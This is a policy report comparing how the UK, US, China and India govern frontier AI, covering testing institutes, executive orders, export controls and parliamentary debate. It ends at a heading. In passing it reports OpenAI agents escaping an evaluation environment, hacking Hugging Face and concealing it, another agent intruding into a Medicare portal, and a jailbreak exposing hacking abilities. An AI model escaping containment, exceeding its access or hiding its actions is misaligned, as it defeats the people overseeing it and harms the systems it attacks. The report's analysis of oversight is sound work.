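# How the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India govern frontier AI, and what their differences mean for common standards

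## Frontier AI and the tools for governing it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write, program, analyse documents and images, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. To govern them, the United Kingdom relies on broad principles and a state testing institute, the United States on executive action and testing by agreement, China on binding rules for AI services, and India on voluntary guidelines and firm rules against synthetic misinformation.

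Developers in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. In 2023, the UK founded the first state institute for testing them. India is a very large market, and its government speaks for many countries that have no frontier developers.

### What counts as frontier AI

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, gives an early official definition of frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the abilities of the best models of the day. Because the best models keep improving, a model that led the field in 2023 no longer meets the definition, even though the model itself has not changed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses nearly the same wording.

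*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), by a largely Chinese expert group at the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI to include leading models in specialised fields, as well as the software agents and robots that run on frontier models. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins could qualify under this definition, though the UK paper excludes such systems. The definition sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

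The American government's working definition is much narrower. A model is a "covered frontier model" if its hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. The framework for applying this definition is unpublished, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed people briefed at the White House, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. A powerful model that anyone can download would therefore fall outside the American framework, though it counts as frontier AI under the British and Chinese-led definitions.

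### Why one country's rules reach others

Few countries can build these models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the US and 35 from China in 2025, with companies making over 90% of the world's total. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so these figures probably understate how concentrated frontier development is. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that most developing countries have no frontier developers and depend on technology from the US or China.

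Frontier AI is used far more widely than it is produced, though use is uneven. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries, over half the population used them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under 10%. A decision in Washington or Beijing about whether and how to release a model therefore determines what a bank in Mumbai or a hospital in Nairobi can use, and what local criminals can use against them.

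How much a government can do after a model is released depends on who holds its weights. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through a service it controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models open source, although most of their developers withhold the training data and code.

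The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, bar a customer, or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because although hosting sites such as Hugging Face can stop casual users by taking the file down, copies survive on private machines. A skilled user can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. But open weights have large benefits too, because small teams can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking and run it on their own computers without sending sensitive data abroad. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists "responsible openness of AI models" among the needs of India and the Global South.

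Open-weight models also follow closed ones more closely than they used to. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, found that open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months in hacking ability. By July 2026, it measured a shorter lag. AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps by closed ones. If they do, an ability that one government restricts to a company's service could be free to download from another country within months.

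### What a frontier standard is

A frontier AI standard is a shared rule or method for testing, reporting on, securing or releasing frontier models. The clearest example is an agreed test and threshold for hacking ability, and most of its components already exist.

AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and it scores models by how many steps they complete without human help. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, a rough measure of effort), OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 completed an average of 9.8. No run by any of the seven models in that comparison got past step 22. AISI reported that by May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

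Suppose several governments agreed that each developer must run this test ten times before releasing a model. If the model completed the attack even once, a government tester would examine it before the public could use it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have required this examination, but the seven earlier models would not.

To get that far, the governments would have had to agree on the task, the test conditions, the threshold, and what happens to a model that crosses it. AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, so two laboratories using different budgets could give the same model very different scores. In July 2026 a network of public testing bodies, which includes the UK and the US but not China or India, completed its first shared guide to testing. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions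 in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings and scoring, ways to draw out a model's full ability, and record-keeping, but not a threshold for release.

Thresholds are harder to agree on. US aviation has a precise one: the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of insights from the 2025 Paris summit, reports that participants in the discussions doubted AI could copy this soon, because frontier systems are new, keep changing and have little accident history. A threshold based on ability, such as completing the attack on AISI's simulated network, avoids the need to calculate a probability of disaster but is a weaker measure of real danger. The simulated network has no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there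 might still fail against a well-guarded company.

The US already has a hacking test with a threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026) directs agencies to develop a benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the benchmarking and the threshold are classified, and that officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". This secrecy prevents other countries from adopting the test.

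### The tools a government has

A standard needs some instrument to carry it, and governments have eight main ones.

- Principles state aims, such as safety or fairness, and leave regulators or companies to work out what those aims demand in each case. A government can issue them quickly and revise them easily. Ignoring them is not in itself an offence.
- Voluntary commitments are promises that no law enforces. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Many of these rest on "if-then" commitments: if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, say, then the developer tightens security and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues also record pledges by 17 Chinese companies from December 2024.
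- Pre-release testing examines a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank. An agreement of this kind gives the tester knowledge without a veto.
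- Filing and licensing put a public authority between the developer and the launch. Under licensing, nobody may release a model until the authority approves it. Under filing, the Chinese procedure, the provider of a public AI service submits a security assessment to the internet regulator before launch. The two come close together wherever a regulator can reject or delay a filing.
- Transparency laws oblige developers to publish their safety frameworks and, in many cases, to report serious incidents. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, work this way, and RAISE sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports. Neither law has an official judge whether a model is safe enough.
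- Content rules apply to what a model produces. China requires labels on AI-generated content. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images that someone has published without consent, deepfakes included, as the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025*, an Indian think tank's survey, notes.
- Liability settles who pays, or who faces prosecution, once harm has happened. It spares officials from judging a model in advance, but it needs a defendant, and the law has no clear answer when a stranger modifies an open-weight model to do harm.
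- Export control limits the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. AI chips are an obvious target, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. On 12 June 2026 the US government turned the tool on models themselves, with a directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

Testing, filing and licensing can all catch a dangerous open-weight model, but only if they happen before its release. Afterwards, a government can pursue people who misuse the model or police what they publish with it, but there is no central service to shut down. The American decision to leave open models out of pre-release testing is therefore odd, because that testing is the last chance to act on the model itself.

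All four governments also know of the binding alternative, the European Union's AI Act. It sets transparency, copyright and safety duties for general-purpose models in a single law, with a Code of Practice to guide compliance. CSIS judges that the European regime covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law.

### Five questions for comparing the four

Five questions show the differences between countries better than labels such as "light-touch" or "strict", because a country can be strict about forged videos and relaxed about models that hack.

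1. Is the rule binding? The text of a rule does not always settle this. Executive Order 14409 rules out using its testing provisions to create mandatory licensing, yet ten days after it appeared the same government used export control to cut foreigners off from two models.

2. What triggers it? A rule may apply once a model's training has used a certain amount of computing power, once the model shows a certain ability, once a company offers it to the public, or once someone makes a certain kind of content with it. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, used computing power: it required disclosures about models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply mainly to services for the public. They leave out research, companies' internal use and services solely for clients overseas, as the Takshashila Institution explains,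 so a model can be very capable and still not set them off.

3. Who tests? The developer knows the model best and has the most to gain from a pass. A state institute is more independent, but without legal powers it sees only what the developer agrees to show. Private auditors are a further option, and American legislators cannot settle on it. California's added an audit requirement to S.B. 53 and took it out again before the final text, while Illinois kept one in its S.B. 315.

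4. Can anyone stop a release? Sometimes only the company can. Meta's safety framework, for instance, rules out releasing a model that the company rates as high risk. A regulator that can refuse a filing has the same power over other people's models. Testers who work by agreement can warn the developer and the government, and must then rely on one of them to act.

5. Which harm is in view? American state bills on frontier models define catastrophe by body count and cost, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. Qiao and colleagues rank misuse and crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns today, and treat loss of control over AI as a graver but less well understood danger. The choice of harm shapes the answers to the other four questions. A government worried mainly about forged election videos can wait for the video to appear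 and order its removal, but one worried about engineered pathogens has to examine the model before anyone can download it.

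## The United Kingdom's approach: principles and a testing institute

Britain has no law written for frontier AI. Existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, and AISI tests models by agreement. A Conservative government set up both arrangements in 2023. Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the biggest developers, but by early December 2026 had not introduced a bill to impose them.

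### Five principles and the regulators that apply them

The principles come from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal policy statement) that Rishi Sunak's government published in March 2023.

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand attack.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, where the stakes justify it, how the system reaches its results.
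- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- Accountability and governance: an identifiable person or organisation should answer for the system.
- Contestability and redress: people whom it harms should have a way to challenge the outcome.

Ministers chose not to put these principles into law. They argued that rigid legal duties could hold back innovation and would soon lag behind the technology. They also wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than AI itself. A language model carries far more risk when it advises a hospital on doses than when it writes adverts for a furniture shop, and a health regulator can judge the hospital use better than a new AI authority could. So the government created no AI regulator and gave existing regulators no new powers. It expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles,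 but neither it nor its successors have done so.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has applied the fairness principle. In November 2024 it published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. The ICO acted under data protection law, which already required organisations to handle personal data fairly, and the white paper gave it a shared vocabulary with other regulators but no new powers.

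Where no such statute exists, the principles have much less force. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, a think tank's analysis, praises the approach as adaptable but finds that many regulators lack money, powers and technical expertise. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, is more critical. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and less chance of spotting a fault. Its examples include tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and tools that flag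 workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee wants a dedicated AI law.

Dividing oversight among regulators by field works worst for frontier models. The ICO can examine a recruitment tool because recruitment uses personal data. But a general-purpose model that could plan a cyberattack or help with a pathogen falls within no regulator's field until someone uses it for a particular purpose, which may be too late if the model is open-weight.

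### How the AI Security Institute works

AISI fills part of that gap. Sunak launched it around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, building on a government taskforce that had started with £100 million. It is a research organisation inside government and has no statute of its own.

AISI gets access to models by asking developers for it. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not binding and some did not comply. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models, and called on the next government to name any company that had refused, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. Relations later improved. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI was among the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before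 deployment, including with Anthropic on Mythos, according to Westminster Brief's record. This does not necessarily mean that AISI tested all of those companies' models.

A developer's consent may not be enough, because most of the developers are American and the US government can intervene. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

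In a typical test before release, the developer gives AISI an early version of the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off so that testers can also measure abilities the safeguards would block. AISI staff give it sets of expert questions and long tasks, such as the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Specialists also try to get past the safeguards that the developer plans to ship. The tests mainly cover hacking, chemistry and biology, the model's ability to act outside human control, and the strength of its safeguards. They must be replaced constantly as models improve. For example, in late 2026, two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

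The developer receives detailed findings in private and can fix problems before launch. AISI publishes a selection of its findings in reports on particular models, research papers and a *Frontier AI Trends Report* that pools results across many models. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so that other laboratories can repeat its methods. But MPs on the science committee asked AISI to disclose which models it had tested before release, what it found and whether it had asked for changes, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

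In 2025 AISI reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which made it large for a public body of this kind but small compared with any of the companies whose work it examines. The Budget has since allocated another £500 million to frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). It is unclear how much of that will reach AISI.

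AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" and narrowed its remit. The institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also have a new team on criminal misuse. The change gave AISI a clearer purpose and a subject on which it could work with Washington. But it left harms like those in the human rights committee's report to regulators that, according to the committee's evidence, nobody co-ordinates.

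AISI cannot require developers to provide a model, report an incident or delay a launch. According to Gilbert + Tobin, it said from early on that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. If AISI judges a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it.

### The frontier law that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to change this with "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, contained a similar commitment (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). In November 2024 Kyle described a fairly modest bill that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make AISI independent of ministers.

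Officials began drafting a bill, but the public consultation that was meant to come first was repeatedly delayed. A speaker in proceedings published by the UK Parliament complained that the bill's scope was also shrinking. The government had said the bill would target "tomorrow's models, not today's", so it might do nothing about systems already in wide use, such as ChatGPT. The drafting lapsed while Keir Starmer was still prime minister, and the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

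In a House of Lords debate on AI regulation on 4 June, one peer argued that states are reluctant to regulate AI companies because the technology is being built privately, whereas nuclear technology began in government laboratories (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said the US fears falling behind China, while the UK fears impeding growth and points to Europe as a warning. The peer also found it odd that ministers would legislate on cybersecurity but hesitate over AI safety.

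Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer that summer and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill and AISI. Narayan became a minister attending Cabinet, in a post split between the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November, the web page carrying a letter to Burnham from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), still listed the institute under the abolished department.

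By then events had revived the argument for a law. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether he still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). That month Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, committing only to "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

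The plans Narayan announced on 12 October were mostly about defence. The government would use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, which had already found more than 400 flaws in public sector software. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department would work out how to contain rogue AI agents. Narayan also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament and deals mainly with essential services such as energy, water and health. The amendments would cover loss of control over AI, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and reviews afterwards. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that how the reporting rules worked would depend on which organisations they covered and how they defined "frontier" and "incident".

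One amendment may go much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in mid-October the government tabled a clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, ministers will gain much of what the abandoned bill would have given AISI. When Burnham's office described the bill on 30 November, it mentioned tougher rules for essential services, the inclusion of data centres and IT providers, and a 24-hour limit for reporting serious attacks, but not this power.

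As Rough explains, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. They had made none by mid-October.

### The committee's ten gaps

On 13 October Byrne's committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. The next day, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term investigation.

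Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so the report's demands come largely from the governing party's own MPs. The members praise AISI's work and list ten gaps in the framework around it.

1. Britain has no definition of acceptable harm and no thresholds for risk.
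2. No statute gives the authorities access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what developers claim about safety.
4. Controls on training, containment and a company's internal use of a model are too weak. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only at public release would have missed it.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
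6. They need not report incidents either. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light.
7. No authority has adequate powers to restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, which chiefly means open-weight models. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress, and liability is unclear.
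10. Whistleblowers lack protection, although the committee's own inquiry opened with evidence from people who had left frontier companies.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that five approaches may be necessary together, because each has limits. Targeted laws can deal precisely with known problems, such as the lack of a duty to report incidents, but will miss dangers that legislators did not foresee. The committee proposes to cover those with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British workplace safety law has a similar structure. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even if no rule mentions the particular machine involved. Under a general duty, however, developers may not know how much is enough until a regulator or court decides. A framework of digital rights would give individuals protections and remedies. Criminal law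 would punish people who misuse models, but would help little when an agent causes damage that nobody intended. An international convention on AI safety could cover developers beyond the reach of British courts if their governments signed it.

Filling the gaps would take a regulator that could demand access to the model, receive incident reports and order a halt. AISI is not a regulator, and the committee wants the voluntary co-operation the institute depends on to continue and grow stronger. The committee also thinks a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards it needs. A regulator would then enforce the level of safety ministers had set, under rules flexible enough to change with the technology.

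The title *Guardrails for growth* answers the objection that rules impede growth. Using OECD estimates, the committee calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those gains depend on businesses and the public adopting AI, and the committee argues that they will not adopt it unless they trust it. The argument is plausible, but it is stronger for some of the ten gaps than for others. Independent checks and clear liability may well reassure a hospital manager choosing software. Rules on how a San Francisco laboratory contains its unreleased models would probably matter much less to that choice, and the reason for having them is safety.

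### The government's case

Ministers acknowledge the danger while defending the present arrangement. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office called this a "dangerous tipping point". The government argues that a British statute is the wrong instrument for this kind of danger.

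Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. It would be a problem, he said, if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, adds that Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release because he thought it would be counter-productive. He described much of the race as a contest between the US and China, and said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

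The argument is that a law meant to make Britain safer could leave it exposed to the same models and less well informed about them. The committee accepts that companies in the US and China develop most of the leading models, and a company that dislikes a British legal duty can launch elsewhere and leave Britain out. British hospitals and businesses would then lose a useful tool. A criminal abroad could still use the model against a British target, while British defenders could not use it to find their own weaknesses. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its advance access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

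Before Reynolds spoke, ministers had also made an argument about the speed of change. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where the technology is going, in evidence published by the UK Parliament. On this view, the state should first build its own expertise, above all in AISI, and then act quickly on particular harms as they appear. In December 2025 Narayan told MPs that the approach to AI laws must balance growth with safety and stay adaptable (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He pointed to a proposed AI Growth Lab, where companies could test products under targeted changes to existing rules while regulators watched closely. A statute that fixed its definition of a frontier model in 2024 would have needed revising several times by now.

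The government prefers to pursue stronger rules internationally. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members, which include the US, China and India, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for it: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Incident reporting and independent checks are also on the committee's list of gaps. Ministers and the committee agree on much of what developers should do, but disagree about whether Britain should require it before other countries are ready to.

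Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever its developer is based. His committee adds that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access to a new model, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about its safety. The American block on foreign testers also weakens Reynolds's argument somewhat, because AISI lost access in 2026 even though Britain had not passed any frontier law.

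The October clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is harder to reconcile with what Reynolds said. If Smith describes it correctly, it would create a power to inspect and test foreign developers, the kind of legal step that might put them off. Ministers could reasonably answer that a reserve power is milder than a duty to submit every model, since a company that co-operates might never be subject to it, and that AISI would have a power to use when a developer refuses. By making that argument, ministers would also concede the committee's point that asking is sometimes not enough.

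## The United States' approach: executive orders and voluntary testing

Most of the companies that British ministers fear driving away are American, and Congress could regulate them with one statute. By early December 2026 it had not passed one for frontier AI, and presidents had acted through executive orders instead. An executive order instructs federal agencies, but it cannot create new duties or penalties for companies unless a law already gives the government that power. The next president can also revoke it quickly.

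### From the 2023 commitments to CAISI

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts. No law enforced the promise. Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, did require companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that computing power is an appealing trigger because a company can measure it and knows the figure before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, because more efficient methods reach the same abilities with less computing, and further training that uses little computing can change what a model can do without taking it past the threshold.

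Donald Trump campaigned on repealing the order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and its main aim was to stay ahead of China. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in focus from safety, such as keeping AI in line with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

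The federal testing body remained in place after the repeal. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Like AISI in Britain, it relies on developers to share their models voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after public release.

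In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed as well. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Action Plan and the Commerce secretary's instructions. The agreements cover tests before release, further assessments afterwards, and joint research. CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, had replaced the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, whom the administration had reportedly pushed out after four days.

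CAISI is small for this job. A briefing from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat who wants to expand it, puts its yearly appropriation at $15 million, less than a quarter of the funding AISI reported for 2025. It is also becoming less open. CAISI had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing reports of its assessments. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not required publication.

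### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The administration's interest in testing grew after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help, and Anthropic restricted its release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on 2 June was less strict than the one Hassett had described.

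Much of it concerns defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening government networks and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to co-ordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. They were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The government wants defenders to have models that find flaws before attackers do, because both can use them.

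Section 3 of the White House order sets out how that head start would work.

1. Agencies develop the classified hacking benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, until 1 August, to do this.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a given model qualifies. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, among others, but does not need their consent.
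3. A developer may approach the government while a model is still in development to find out whether it will qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.
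5. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order's 30-day review comes before a model's release to *other trusted partners*, not before its public release, as many accounts describe it. The order sets no timetable for what happens after that. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could stay within this circle indefinitely if its developer and the government agreed to keep it there. The order also does not define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one. Because it creates no rights enforceable against the government, a developer whose review lasted 50 days could not sue under the order.

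The administration needed a statute to make testing compulsory, and the order cites no specific statute for its testing provisions. Just Security argues that courts would have quickly blocked a compulsory permit system without one. Companies had reasons to join voluntarily. They could work closely with the agencies that know most about foreign hackers, and a large developer with access to officials might help shape rules that its smaller rivals would have to follow. According to press reports that Just Security cites, an earlier plan had a 90-day review period, and cutting it to 30 days was critical to easing the industry's doubts.

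The Congressional Research Service is more concerned about gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find a serious danger. Federal systems would also become a target if they held sensitive details of models and vulnerabilities. The order provided no new money for this work.

### The framework nobody has published

In early August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework had been completed by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires secrecy for the hacking benchmark but not for the framework, which outside observers had expected to read. To explain why the framework was not public, the official said that the government does not have to share a document with everyone merely because it is unclassified.

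Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended or heard about White House briefings and spoke anonymously to Axios. They said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", the two conditions that bring a closed model under it. Open models are excluded, and a further clause rules out reading the framework as a restriction on them after release. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense for testing what the public will receive but leaves little time to fix a deep flaw.

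Companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out, and those not invited to the briefings did not know what the framework said. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely excluded open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the text. OpenAI has already read it, and a start-up that plans to compete with OpenAI next year might also want to know what its model will have to go through.

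The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, including which models it covers and who may read it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it had other ways to stop a model. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and Mythos 5, a sister model with restricted access. On the evening of Friday 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the company had to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether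 inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said that it could comply only by switching the models off for everybody.

An unnamed official explained the reasons to Axios, according to Transformer. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and officials were apparently worried that it could give ordinary users Fable's full hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. Customers such as universities, health systems and banks had discovered without warning that Washington could cut off a supplier they depended on, and customers abroad had lost the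 models too.

The order's clause against licensing, Section 3(c), did not prevent this, because it limits only how Section 3 can be interpreted and leaves the government's other powers alone. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the directive applied to Anthropic's staff. It is less clear that a company exports a model when a foreign customer queries it, since the customer receives only answers and the weights stay on the company's servers. Transformer objects that the government used export law for a purpose it was not designed for, and argues that officials knew a ban on foreigners would take the models away from Americans as well.

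Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The analysis describes a request that OpenAI followed, and mentions no directive.

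### Whether this is licensing

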